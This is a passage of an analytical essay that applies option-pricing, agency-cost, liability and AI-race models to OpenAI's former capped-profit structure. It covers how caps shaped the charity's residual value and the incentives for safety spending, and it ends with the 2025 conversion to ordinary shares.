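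The formula also measures how closely the capped holders' interests matched those of ordinary owners. With 60 per cent volatility, a 10 per cent rise in the company's value in early 2023 would have added 8.8 per cent to the value of their claims. At the October 2025 value of $500 billion, the same rise would have added 3.3 per cent. This fits Merton's result that risky debt behaves more like ownership than like a safe loan when the present value of the promised sum exceeds the value of the company. The promised $275 billion had a present value of $225 billion, far more than the company's value in early 2023 but less than half its value in October 2025. Microsoft's finance chief thought in 2019 that the cap hardly constrained anyone. That was therefore still about right in 2023, but by 2025 the capped holders' position was closer to that of lenders.

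### A ceiling that grows by 20 per cent a year

The formula can handle a rising ceiling if K in it becomes the ceiling on the payout date. After one increase of 20 per cent on every target, the ceiling would have been $330 billion in late 2025, and a company worth $500 billion that paid out at once would have left the charity $170 billion. After five more increases the ceiling would be $821 billion, and after ten more, $2,043 billion. With 4 per cent interest, the residual would be worth the following, in billions of dollars:

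| Volatility | Paid out at once | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 170 | 132 | 82 | 54 |
| 50% | 170 | 159 | 170 | 175 |
| 60% | 170 | 174 | 212 | 236 |

Delay now has two opposite effects on the charity. The ceiling grows by 20 per cent a year and the interest rate is only 4 per cent, so the present value of what the company must pay before the charity gets anything rises by about 15 per cent a year, from $330 billion to $672 billion over five years and $1,370 billion over ten. If the company's value grew steadily at 4 per cent, the ceiling would overtake it in less than three years and leave the charity nothing. But a longer wait also gives the company more time to become worth many times the ceiling, and if it falls short, the charity loses no more than its residual.

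Which effect is larger depends on volatility. At 30 per cent volatility, a five-year delay costs the charity $88 billion, more than half of what it would get immediately. At 50 per cent, the same delay costs it almost nothing. Over very long horizons, the residual becomes worthless if volatility is below about 53 per cent and accounts for almost the whole value of the company if volatility is higher.

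The high-volatility figures depend on rare outcomes. In the ten-year case at 60 per cent volatility, the charity receives nothing 93 per cent of the time under the formula, and about $5 trillion on average in the other 7 per cent. A charity that wants to fund grants steadily might prefer a much smaller guaranteed sum, even if a diversified investor would pay $236 billion for the claim.

Delay reduces the value of the charity's residual when the ceiling grows faster than the interest rate, the company is already worth nearly as much as the ceiling or more, and its value is not too volatile. In this model, waiting would never reduce the residual's value if the ceiling grew at 4 per cent or less. The contract's inflation adjustment increases the loss from delay. With inflation at 3 per cent, the five-year residual at 30 per cent volatility would fall from $82 billion to about $65 billion.

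When the company was worth far less than the ceiling, the charity lost nothing by not being paid at once, but the growth clause still reduced the value of its residual. In early 2023, assuming a ten-year wait and 60 per cent volatility, the residual would have been worth about $9 billion with a fixed ceiling, but $3.4 billion if eight increases had raised the ceiling to $1,182 billion by the end of that period.

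The choice of date therefore became valuable. Robert Merton had shown in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) that the holder of a call on a share that pays no dividends should never exercise it early. Black and Scholes pointed out an exception, that a warrant whose strike changes on set dates may be worth exercising just before a change. With the company worth $500 billion, a payout just before the ceiling's first rise would have left the charity $225 billion, compared with $170 billion just after it. But the charity could not simply choose the date, because the 2019 terms let Microsoft block a payout. If volatility was low, each year Microsoft did so would have moved money from the charity to the capped holders.

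All of this assumes that every target grew. If only Microsoft's $60 billion target grew, the ceiling in late 2025 was $287 billion and an immediate payout would have left the charity $213 billion. At 30 per cent volatility, the residual would have been worth $218 billion over five years and $202 billion over ten, so delay would have cost the charity very little. The difference between the two readings is worth more than $100 billion to the charity over five years.

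### How well the model fits OpenAI

Black and Scholes assumed that investors could trade the share at every moment, borrow at the safe rate, and sell shares they did not own. None of this was possible with OpenAI, whose stock changed hands only in private deals. Black and Scholes also derived the formula from a theory in which investors care only about the risk they cannot remove by diversifying. That version depends less on hedging, but it still works only if the company's value moves smoothly and someone can estimate its volatility. OpenAI's reported valuations rose from $29 billion to $157 billion to $500 billion in under three years, which is good evidence of the trend but almost none of the volatility.

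V, the value of the whole company, is also uncertain. A reported valuation applies the price of the newest stakes to all of them, which is a known problem with venture-backed companies. Before the conversion, OpenAI's buyers were paying for capped claims, so the $29 billion valuation may have left out the charity's residual entirely. If the capped claims alone were worth $29 billion, the formula puts the whole company at about $32 billion, assuming 60 per cent volatility. The difference is small for 2023, but leaving out the residual would have mattered far more by the time the company approached its ceiling.

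The figures would be imprecise even with a market price. When Black and Scholes tested their formula on traded options, buyers consistently paid more than it predicted, and the market seemed to underestimate the effect of differences in volatility on an option's value. For OpenAI, raising volatility from 30 to 60 per cent more than doubles the value of the five-year residual when the ceiling grows, and nobody knows which volatility is closer to the truth. The dollar amounts are therefore useful only for comparing cases.

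The direction of the volatility effect is much more certain, because it does not depend on the formula. It follows from the shape of the payoffs, which are convex for the charity and concave for the capped holders, and it holds for any distribution of outcomes.

AI companies' values may also jump after a breakthrough, a serious accident or a court ruling. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, studied a share whose price moves a little all the time and occasionally jumps when important news arrives. Selling options to cancel the share's risk fails when the price jumps. Merton found that an option on such a share is worth more than one on an otherwise identical share that cannot jump. He also found that an investor who knows how much the share varies overall, but believes that it never jumps, pays too much for options with a strike near the current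 price and too little for options with a strike far from it. The formula, which assumes no jumps, therefore probably undervalues the residual in early 2023, when the ceiling was more than nine times the company's value, and overvalues it when the ceiling is close to that value.

Merton's model also covers a company that may suddenly become worthless, as a business that could cause a disaster might. An option on such a company is worth more than an option on one without that risk and with the same value today, because buyers would pay the same price for the riskier company only if it did better whenever it survived. With the company worth $500 billion, a fixed ceiling of $275 billion, five years to payout and 30 per cent volatility, a 5 per cent yearly chance of ruin raises the residual from $287 billion to about $329 billion. But this holds only if the risk of ruin comes with an extra chance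 of success large enough to keep V at $500 billion. If the risk were simply added, V would fall to $389 billion and the residual to $224 billion. An avoidable risk of disaster therefore hurts the charity along with everyone else.

Merton still had to assume that jumps affect one company at a time, like the discovery of an oil well or the loss of a lawsuit, so that investors can spread the risk. But AI companies often fall in value together. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that OpenAI cut its target for a fundraising round by $10 billion in October 2026 because some investors had reduced their commitments during an AI sell-off. Investors cannot diversify away a jump that hits the whole sector, so they will demand a discount that the model leaves out.

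Very large outcomes can completely change the split between the capped claims and the residual. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi quotes Garrison Lovely's calculation, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, that OpenAI might be worth $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. Microsoft's capped share would then be less than 1 per cent. The company's price today limits how likely that scenario can be. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion now and the $30.9 trillion would arrive in five years, buyers cannot be assigning that outcome much more than a 2 per cent chance, after allowing for 4 per cent interest and ignoring any extra reward for risk. Suppose, at the extreme, that the whole $500 billion reflects that 2 per cent chance and OpenAI is otherwise worth nothing. Then the residual accounts for more than $495 billion and all the capped claims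 together for about $4 billion. With a certain outcome and an immediate payout, the same $500 billion would split $225 billion to $275 billion. Thezvi's argument that most of the possible profit lay above the caps is right if a large part of the company's value came from such outcomes.

Unlike the lender in Merton's 1974 model, OpenAI's investors also could not demand a fixed sum on a fixed day or take over the company if it failed to pay. Samuelson (1965), in *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, had already found that a warrant's value approaches that of the share itself as its life lengthens. Similarly, if OpenAI's ceiling were fixed and the company kept reinvesting its money, nearly all the value would pass to the charity. At 30 per cent volatility and a company value of $500 billion, the residual would be worth $399 billion if the payout came after twenty years. Investors who could not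 demand payment therefore had good reason to ask for a ceiling that grew, though 20 per cent a year was far more than they needed to keep up with the interest rate. Whether waiting costs investors anything still depends on how the ceiling's growth compares with the interest rate, but the size of that cost depends on a payout date that the contracts never fixed.

The ceiling was not fixed either, because OpenAI kept admitting capped investors who ranked ahead of the residual. Merton ruled this out by assuming that the company could not issue new claims of equal or higher rank. Lenders want such a rule because, as Black and Scholes showed, existing bondholders lose and shareholders gain when a company issues more bonds to buy back its shares. At OpenAI the new money stayed in the company, and its effect on the charity depended on how close the company already was to its ceiling. Microsoft's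 last $10 billion, with its cap of $60 billion, raised the ceiling from $215 billion to $275 billion. If it also raised the company's value from $19 billion to $29 billion, the ceiling fell from about 11 times that value to 9.5 times, and the residual, priced over five years at 60 per cent volatility, rose from $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion. If the company had been worth $500 billion, the same deal would have cut an immediate payout to the charity by $50 billion, because the ceiling would have risen by $60 billion and the company's value by only $10 billion. The charity could therefore be generous with caps while the company was small, but each new capped investor would have cost it more as the company grew.

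The formula also takes V as given, regardless of how the claims on it are structured. Merton's *Contingent claims pricing and the M-M theorem* supports this assumption by extending the Modigliani–Miller theorem to companies that might go bankrupt. But if caps lead managers to choose different projects, V and σ both change, and the option formula alone cannot show by how much.

OpenAI, Microsoft and two state attorneys general settled the claims by negotiation rather than pricing them by formula. Levine described how the two companies' banks would argue. Morgan Stanley, for Microsoft, had reason to say that profits would be modest, because Microsoft's share was largest in that case, while Goldman Sachs, for OpenAI, had reason to say that they would be enormous. Had the banks used the formula, they could also have disputed volatility, since a higher estimate would have favoured the charity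 even if they agreed on the company's value.

In late 2024, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not say whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The model produces nearly that range from ordinary inputs. With the company worth $157 billion and five years to payout, the residual is worth $98 billion if the ceiling stays at $275 billion and volatility is 90 per cent, and $2 billion if the ceiling grows by 20 per cent a year and volatility is 30 per cent. The stake that OpenAI reportedly planned to give the charity at the time, worth about $37.5 billion, corresponds to a volatility of about 40 per cent with a fixed ceiling, or a little over 60 per cent with a growing one. Levine's simpler method, which puts the company's current value into the waterfall, would have valued the residual at zero. He called his arithmetic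 crude, and its main omission is the chance that the company's value will exceed the ceiling by the time of payout.

The charity also controlled the company, and the formula does not price that control. Transformer quoted lawyers who disagreed about whether investors had to pay for it separately. The investors evidently wanted it removed, because they could demand their $6.6 billion back with 9 per cent interest if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's law programme on nonprofits, doubted that the charity's board would bargain hard with Altman.

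Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from regulators. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had held "extensive negotiations" with OpenAI and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Microsoft's part of the deal covered cloud computing as well as shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

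The charity received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. If every target had grown once, an immediate payout under the old terms would have given it $170 billion, and a payout after five years would have been worth $82 billion to $212 billion, depending on volatility. The conversion also gave it rights to further shares. At the end of 2025 its whole holding was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion for those rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

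## Choosing between a capability bet and safety spending: the models

The option formula cannot show which projects managers will choose. Models of that choice usually start with a lender and an owner, and their results apply with few changes to OpenAI's capped investors and charity.

### How debt rewards a gamble

Jensen and Meckling (1976) observe in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. They compare the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake.

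In their model, an owner chooses between two projects that cost the same and are worth the same on average, but one has a wider range of outcomes. An owner who has borrowed nothing is indifferent between them. If the owner borrows money after promising to take the safer project, then switches to the riskier one, the shares gain value and the debt loses the same amount.

The owner can gain from the switch even when the riskier project is worth less on average. Suppose a company owes a lender 100 (amounts in this section's examples are in millions of dollars). One plan leaves the company worth 300 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, an average of 270. A gamble leaves it worth 500 with 50 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, an average of 250. The gamble lowers the company's average value by 20, but it also cuts the lender's expected repayment from 90 to 50, so the owner's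 expected payoff rises from 180 to 200. The owner gains whenever the lender's expected loss is larger than the fall in the company's average value.

Lenders can anticipate this. A lender who expects the gamble will pay only 50 for the promise of 100, leaving the owner with 50 in cash and shares worth 200, a total of 250. A lender sure of the safer plan would have paid 90, leaving the owner with 90 in cash and shares worth 180, a total of 270. The owner therefore bears the whole loss of 20 and would pay up to that much to prove that the gamble will not happen. Loan contracts often include covenants, which are promises about matters such as dividends and further borrowing. But a covenant that ruled out every risky decision would have to cover most of the firm's operations, and the lenders would practically be running the firm, so some risk-shifting remains.

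Jensen and Meckling mention the opposite problem in a footnote. Bondholders with enough power over managers could push them into projects that are too safe, which would protect the debt but might lower the firm's total value. In another footnote they cite Stewart Myers's finding that a heavily indebted firm may turn down a profitable project because the gains would go to its lenders. Both problems also arise when a charity holds the residual.

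### Three projects under different caps

In this model, a group of capped investors replaces the lender, and a charity that receives everything above the cap replaces the owner. The company has three options. It can carry on as it is, with a 90 per cent chance of being worth 300. It can make a capability bet, with a 50 per cent chance of being worth 600. Or it can spend 10 on a safety programme that halves the chance of failure, giving it a 95 per cent chance of being worth 290. If the company fails, it is worth nothing. The table shows each holder's expected payoff.

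| Holder | Carry on | Capability bet | Safety programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 270 | 300 | 275.5 |
| Investors, cap of 100 | 90 | 50 | 95 |
| Charity, cap of 100 | 180 | 250 | 180.5 |
| Investors, cap of 500 | 270 | 250 | 275.5 |
| Charity, cap of 500 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Investors, cap of 1,000 | 270 | 300 | 275.5 |
| Charity, cap of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sole owner who cares only about the average payoff takes the bet, but investors whose payoff is capped at 100 choose the safety programme. Any project that succeeds pays them in full, so they care only about the chance of success. They would prefer the safety programme even if the bet had a 90 per cent chance of success, which would make it worth 540 to a sole owner. This is the excessive caution that Jensen and Meckling described in their footnote.

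The charity, by contrast, does better financially from the bet. With a cap of 100, the bet brings it 250 on average and the safety programme 180.5. The charity would still do better from the bet if the bet's chance of success were only 37 per cent, although the company as a whole would then be worth 53.5 less than under the safety programme. With a cap of 500, the company can reach the cap only by making the bet, so the charity does better from any bet with some chance of success than from either alternative. A bet with a 5 per cent chance would make the company worth 30 instead of 275.5, and the charity would still prefer it on financial grounds. OpenAI's charity was in a similar position in early 2023, apart from its small capped claim, because the company was worth far less than the ceiling.

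Investors with a cap above 551 prefer the bet. At a cap of exactly 551, investors value a 50 per cent chance of a full payout as much as the safety programme. A cap of 1,000 has no effect because the company can never be worth that much.

The split between investors and charity also changes who pays for safety. If the cap is below 290, the programme's cost of 10 comes entirely out of the charity's residual, while the investors share the benefit of a lower chance of failure. With a cap of 200, the charity expects 90 from carrying on and only 85.5 from the safety programme, so the programme is its worst option. A sole owner would pay at most about 16 to cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent, but investors with a cap of 100 would agree to spend up to 205, which would leave the company worth about 95 if it succeeded.

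At OpenAI, then, the charity controlled the business and held the financial claim that gains value from risk. The investors had more reason for caution, at least once the company's value came near their caps, but their approval rights did not cover the choice of research projects.

### What the charity's mission changes

The table is calculated as if the charity cared only about money. OpenAI's contracts put its mission ahead of every financial stake, and a charity with that mission has to consider how the company affects outsiders.

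If any failure does 400 of harm to people outside the company, the expected harm is 40 from carrying on, 200 from the bet and 20 from the safety programme. Choosing the programme over the bet therefore avoids 180 of harm. A sole owner gives up 24.5 by choosing the programme, and will do so only if a dollar of harm to others matters at least as much as 14 cents of the owner's own money. The investors with a cap of 100 gain from the programme, so they would choose it even if they didn't care about harm to others. The charity gives up 69.5, so a dollar of harm must matter to it at least as much as 39 cents of its own money.

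This is partly how a cap was supposed to work. Weiss quotes OpenAI's explanation that capped returns would encourage investors and staff to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability". As he reconstructs the reasoning, most people will give up some money to protect others, but only up to a point, and a cap reduces how much they have to give up. In the example, this holds for the investors, but once their returns stop at the cap, the temptation passes to whoever holds the residual.

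A charity that gave full weight to harm would choose the safety programme here, but with smaller harms it might not. If a failure did 100 of harm, the programme would avoid only 45, less than the 69.5 the charity would give up by choosing it. A charity that counted only its own money and the harm to outsiders would therefore take the bet. The programme would still be better for everyone taken together, because the company as a whole would give up only 24.5. The charity would reach that answer only if it also counted the investors' losses from the bet, which few people would consider part of its mission.

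The mission can also favour the bet. OpenAI's stated aim is for artificial general intelligence to benefit everyone, and its directors could reasonably expect a successful capability bet to help people who own no shares. If success brought outsiders benefits of 500, the bet would add 250 to their expected gains, more than the extra 180 of expected harm. The choice would then depend on the directors' beliefs about those benefits and harms, which, unlike a cap, cannot be looked up.

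The charity's choice also depends on how it would spend its money, because the first $100 million of grants may do more good than the next. If the good it does rises with the square root of its income, then with a cap of 100 the bet scores 11.2 on average, carrying on scores 12.7 and the safety programme scores 13.1. The charity would then choose safety even if it ignored outsiders. With a cap of 500 it would still take the bet, because the other options pay it nothing.

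The law mostly affects what directors are free to do. Weiss disputes the common assumption that directors of an ordinary company have to put profit first, arguing that in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, they can already spend on safety if they can plausibly claim that it helps shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. OpenAI's capped company went further by making the mission its managers' main duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with those of society. Directors of either company could choose the safety programme over the more profitable bet, but their duty probably wouldn't force them to if they sincerely believed that the bet was better for humanity.

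Directors might also be wrong about the odds. Weiss distinguishes directors who have a conflict of interest from those who lack the competence to judge a risk, and warns that removing the conflict may reduce competence. Technical skill matters most for a system that picks targets by a method nobody can inspect, because the catastrophe is easy to imagine but its likelihood is hard to estimate. It hardly matters for software that picks songs and may gradually narrow people's tastes. A charity's directors can give the right weight to a harm of 400 and still choose badly if the engineers have wrongly told them that the bet fails 5 per cent of the time.

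### When safety is the gamble

In Weiss's example, an owner with a cap of 50 opposes a safety feature that is good for the company. The result differs from that of the three projects because the feature has an uncertain effect on the company's value, whereas the safety programme has a known cost and makes the outcome more certain.

The feature would make the owner's half of the company worth 45 or 60 instead of a certain 50. The owner therefore has a financial reason to object only if the cap is between 45 and 55, and the expected loss is at most 2.5. Weiss adds that even a little concern for society may lead an owner with a very low cap, who has nothing at stake, to support the feature.

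Both results arise because a capped investor compares projects by how often, and by how much, each leaves the payout short of the cap, regardless of whether the risk comes from capability or safety. The capability bet leaves investors with nothing half the time, and the safety programme does so one time in twenty. In Weiss's example, the owner's payout is certain unless the company adds the safety feature.

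Capped investors are also indifferent to variation among outcomes that are all above the cap. With a cap of 100, they would be equally happy with the safety programme or a project that had a 95 per cent chance of paying either 200 or 1,000.

The three-project company can run into Weiss's problem too. Its engineers might want to rebuild the product on a design that people can inspect more easily. The rebuild would leave the company worth 450 with 65 per cent probability. Otherwise a competitor would take its market during the rebuild and the company would be worth nothing. Neither outcome would harm outsiders. The rebuild is worth 292.5 on average, more than carrying on or the safety programme. But investors with a cap of 100 expect only 65 from it, so they prefer the 90 they expect from carrying on, which does 40 of expected harm. The charity expects 227.5 from the rebuild, 47.5 more than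 from carrying on. Here the investors' caution makes the outcome worse for outsiders, because the project they reject could fail commercially without harming anyone.

Real safety spending includes both kinds. Like the safety programme, testing a model before release, guarding its code against theft and monitoring how customers use it have fairly predictable costs and make a bad outcome less likely. Holding a finished model back for a year is closer to the rebuild, because nobody knows what rivals will do in the meantime. Weiss expects capped owners to oppose strategies that give up value now for a possible gain later, and stricter safety standards can be such a strategy.

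### Harm that no holder pays for

None of the payoffs in the table includes the 400 of harm to outsiders. A court could order the company to pay for it, but the company cannot pay more than it has.

Shavell (1986) studied this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, named after the legal term for someone who cannot pay what a court awards. A person with $30,000 in assets who causes an accident will lose $30,000 whether the court awards that sum or $100,000, and so has no financial reason to treat the larger accident as worse. Shavell found that an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million, and then spend too little on running it safely.

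A failure leaves the three-project company with nothing to pay with, so full liability for the 400 of harm would not change any number in the table. A sole owner would still pay only about 16 for a programme that halves the chance of failure. Counting the harm, the programme would be worth up to about 37.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care, x. More care lowers the probability, p(x), of an accident that would cause a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any accident they cause. Those with very few assets take no care, and the others take more care the more they own. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less than the best level of care. This gives them a stronger incentive, because taking that much care frees them from liability, whereas under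 strict liability care only makes having to pay less likely. Some injurers who could not pay for the whole loss will therefore take the best level of care under a negligence rule.

This result suggests that, for companies that could cause more damage than they are worth, a clear safety standard can work where the threat of a large award does not. But it depends on courts knowing the right level of care, which would be difficult for a new AI system, and on care taking effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. A firm that spends 10 on safety and then goes bankrupt has spent money that its victims would otherwise have collected, so its expected cost is less than 10. Safety work at AI developers largely requires money and computing power, so the reply's assumption is more realistic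 for them.

Insurance does not solve the problem on its own. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Shavell shows that someone who cares only about average wealth will therefore buy no cover. Governments can require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out firms with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care only if insurers can see how careful each firm is. Otherwise, it weakens the firm's own reasons to be careful.

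A cap changes who pays when the company causes harm but can afford the damages. Suppose the company succeeds and is worth 300, and a court then orders it to pay 150 in damages. If the cap is 100, the investors still receive 100 and the charity receives 50 instead of 200. The investors lose nothing until the damages exceed 200. They therefore have as much reason as a lender to fear ruin, but much less reason than an ordinary shareholder to worry about moderate lawsuits. A safety feature that pays for itself by preventing such lawsuits benefits only the charity.

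*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the judgment-proof problem to AI developers. It compares the possible damage with the estimated costs to the United States of the coronavirus pandemic ($16 trillion) and Hurricane Katrina ($125 billion). Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other developers should pay the rest, with larger shares for those whose own activities seem riskier. This would give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. He acknowledges that a developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to cover the damage, and suggests that the others should pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. That limits the problem, although a firm that has already lost everything has no further reason to be careful. Under a waterfall like OpenAI's old one, the company's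 contributions would have come out of the charity's residual first, provided the company was worth more than its ceiling.

### When a rival can win

Now suppose a rival makes its own capability bet, also with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the rival succeeds and the company has no breakthrough, the company is worth nothing. If both succeed, each company is worth 300. A sole owner now expects 225 from the bet and about 138 from the safety programme, so the advantage of betting rises from 24.5 to about 87.

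Competition can also change the minds of capped investors, because a cap makes them cautious only if they would still have something left after losing. With a cap of 100, they expect 47.5 from the safety programme and 50 from the bet, so they prefer to join the race. If the rival's success left the company worth 80 instead of nothing, they would expect 85.5 from the safety programme and stay with it.

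*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a model of AI races that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster gives everyone 0. If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a rival's safe win is as good as one's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster.

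If the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 when e is 0.5 chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second developer would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, for an expected payoff of almost 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the leader chose any more safety, the second developer would do better by overtaking.

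A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by developers to give much of any extremely large profit to good causes. In the model, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A number d, called donation enmity, measures how much developers dislike the use of the money, again on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity that affects their choices to:

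e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

A larger pledge lowers this number, because the winner keeps less and the losers also benefit from the donations. The leader can then spend more on safety without tempting the second developer to overtake. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to two developers with capabilities between 0 and 2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Average risk of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
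|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 0.31 | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

In this case the developers are slightly worse off if they pledge half than if they pledge nothing, but better off if they pledge everything. Pledging everything benefits them as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. This limit is higher when the race is more dangerous. With five developers, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 45 per cent and the limit is about 0.67, so the developers would gain from giving everything away even if they disliked the good causes more than a rival's victory.

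OpenAI's cap was a similar promise, but only one developer made it, and in the model the clause takes effect only when every developer has signed. In the formula, taking money from the winner is also not enough to make a race safer, because the pledge works only if the losers value what the money pays for. If d is 1, meaning that developers see the donations as no better than a disaster, enmity stays at e however much they pledge. A rival that distrusted OpenAI's charity would therefore have had little reason to slow down because of the cap.

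The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all developers equally and that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues argue that developers would seldom want to abandon a clause after learning who was ahead. With a lead that gives a safety level of 0.5 and the same donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 62.5 per cent would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, because the leader could then be fully safe. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without a clause would only lose money from one. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer with a large enough windfall might be able to obstruct the courts. OpenAI adopted its cap on its own and kept it for six years.

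More recent models let developers change their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every date how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, depending on how far the leading system has moved beyond a safety threshold. In one outcome, tied firms both pause while they are not too far above the threshold and race once they are well beyond it. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher or the firms are more patient. But both firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can. Restraint is also easier if the firms take some of society's losses into account, which a charity's mission or a legal duty to pay for harm could lead them to do.

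*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for profit, the risk that each firm imposes on the others, and the contest to be first. A cap mainly weakens the contest, since it limits what owners gain from winning. It may make them more impatient, because a fixed maximum payout is worth less the later it arrives. It does not address the risk to other firms.

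Investors can also affect the race by supplying computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves, because developers then add performance faster than they can make it safe. A small subsidy to one of two similar developers may also raise the risk. A very large subsidy lowers it, since the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rival and can spend freely on safety. The paper is about government policy, but a technology company that offers cheap computing power to the developer it has invested in changes prices in the same way.

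All these race models assume that safety slows a developer down and earns it nothing, which is often false for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Fewer errors mean lower costs, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit in fees. A legal minimum raises safety in Tsoy's model, though a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims are mostly not customers. Competition may therefore push a developer to reduce the errors its customers notice while taking bigger chances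 with harms that fall on everyone else.

### Managers who dislike risk

Most of these calculations assume that people care only about the average outcome. This approximation is reasonable for a large investor with stakes in many companies but poor for managers, who may have most of their wealth and their reputation tied to a single company. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers who would find it hard to get an equally good job elsewhere have some reason to avoid bankruptcy, even when a gamble would benefit the shareholders.

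Suppose a manager of the three-project company has no other wealth and receives 1 per cent of everything above 100. This share works like a call option, and the bet pays the manager the most on average: 2.5, compared with about 1.8 for carrying on or for the safety programme. But if the manager's satisfaction from money rises with its square root, the manager prefers the safety programme's 95 per cent chance of 1.9 to the bet's even chance of 5. The safety programme then ranks first and the bet last, as they did for the charity with the same attitude.

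Economists call an option holder's gain from volatility the convexity effect. In 2004 Stephen Ross showed that options also have a magnification effect, which works in the opposite direction. An option makes its holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price, so the same risky project puts more of that wealth at stake.

A share is worth 100, and a risky project would make it worth 80 or 120 with equal odds. One manager owns one share. Another has two options to buy a share for 50, worth 100 in total if exercised today. The project would change the first manager's wealth to 80 or 120 and the second's to 60 or 140. If both have square-root utility, the first would give up about 1 to avoid the project and the second about 4. The options make their holder more cautious because the share price stays well above 50, so the kink in the payoff has no effect. If the strike were 100, an option would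 pay nothing today. Any manager holding one would welcome the project, because it would give the option an even chance of paying 20.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, models a risk-averse manager who is paid with an option on the assets they control and can adjust risk over time. The manager's best strategy ends with the assets worth either far more or far less than the option's strike price. As the asset value approaches zero, the manager increases risk without limit, since the option is almost worthless anyway. At other times the manager may take less risk than when investing personal money, and granting more options makes the manager even more cautious.

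For an AI developer, this suggests that option-like pay is most dangerous when the company is failing and its staff have little left to lose. Managers whose options have already made them rich on paper have a personal reason to avoid a bet that could wipe out their gains, even if the charity or the shareholders would profit from it on average. Each effect's strength depends on the options' strike price and the manager's other wealth and dislike of risk, so only evidence on actual pay can show which is usually stronger.

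## OpenAI's 2025 conversion to ordinary shares and the claims added since

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI swapped the capped claims for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists 26 per cent for the charity, roughly 27 per cent for Microsoft and 47 per cent for current and former employees and other investors. All received the same type of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value without a cap. Microsoft would have held 32.5 per cent without the most recent funding rounds, according to OpenAI (2025).

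The charity also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Class N stock lets it choose the company's directors.

### Funding that depended on the exchange

Some of OpenAI's funding depended on the change. Investors could reclaim the $6.6 billion from October 2024 if the company did not restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in spring 2025 to invest up to $30 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but it could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

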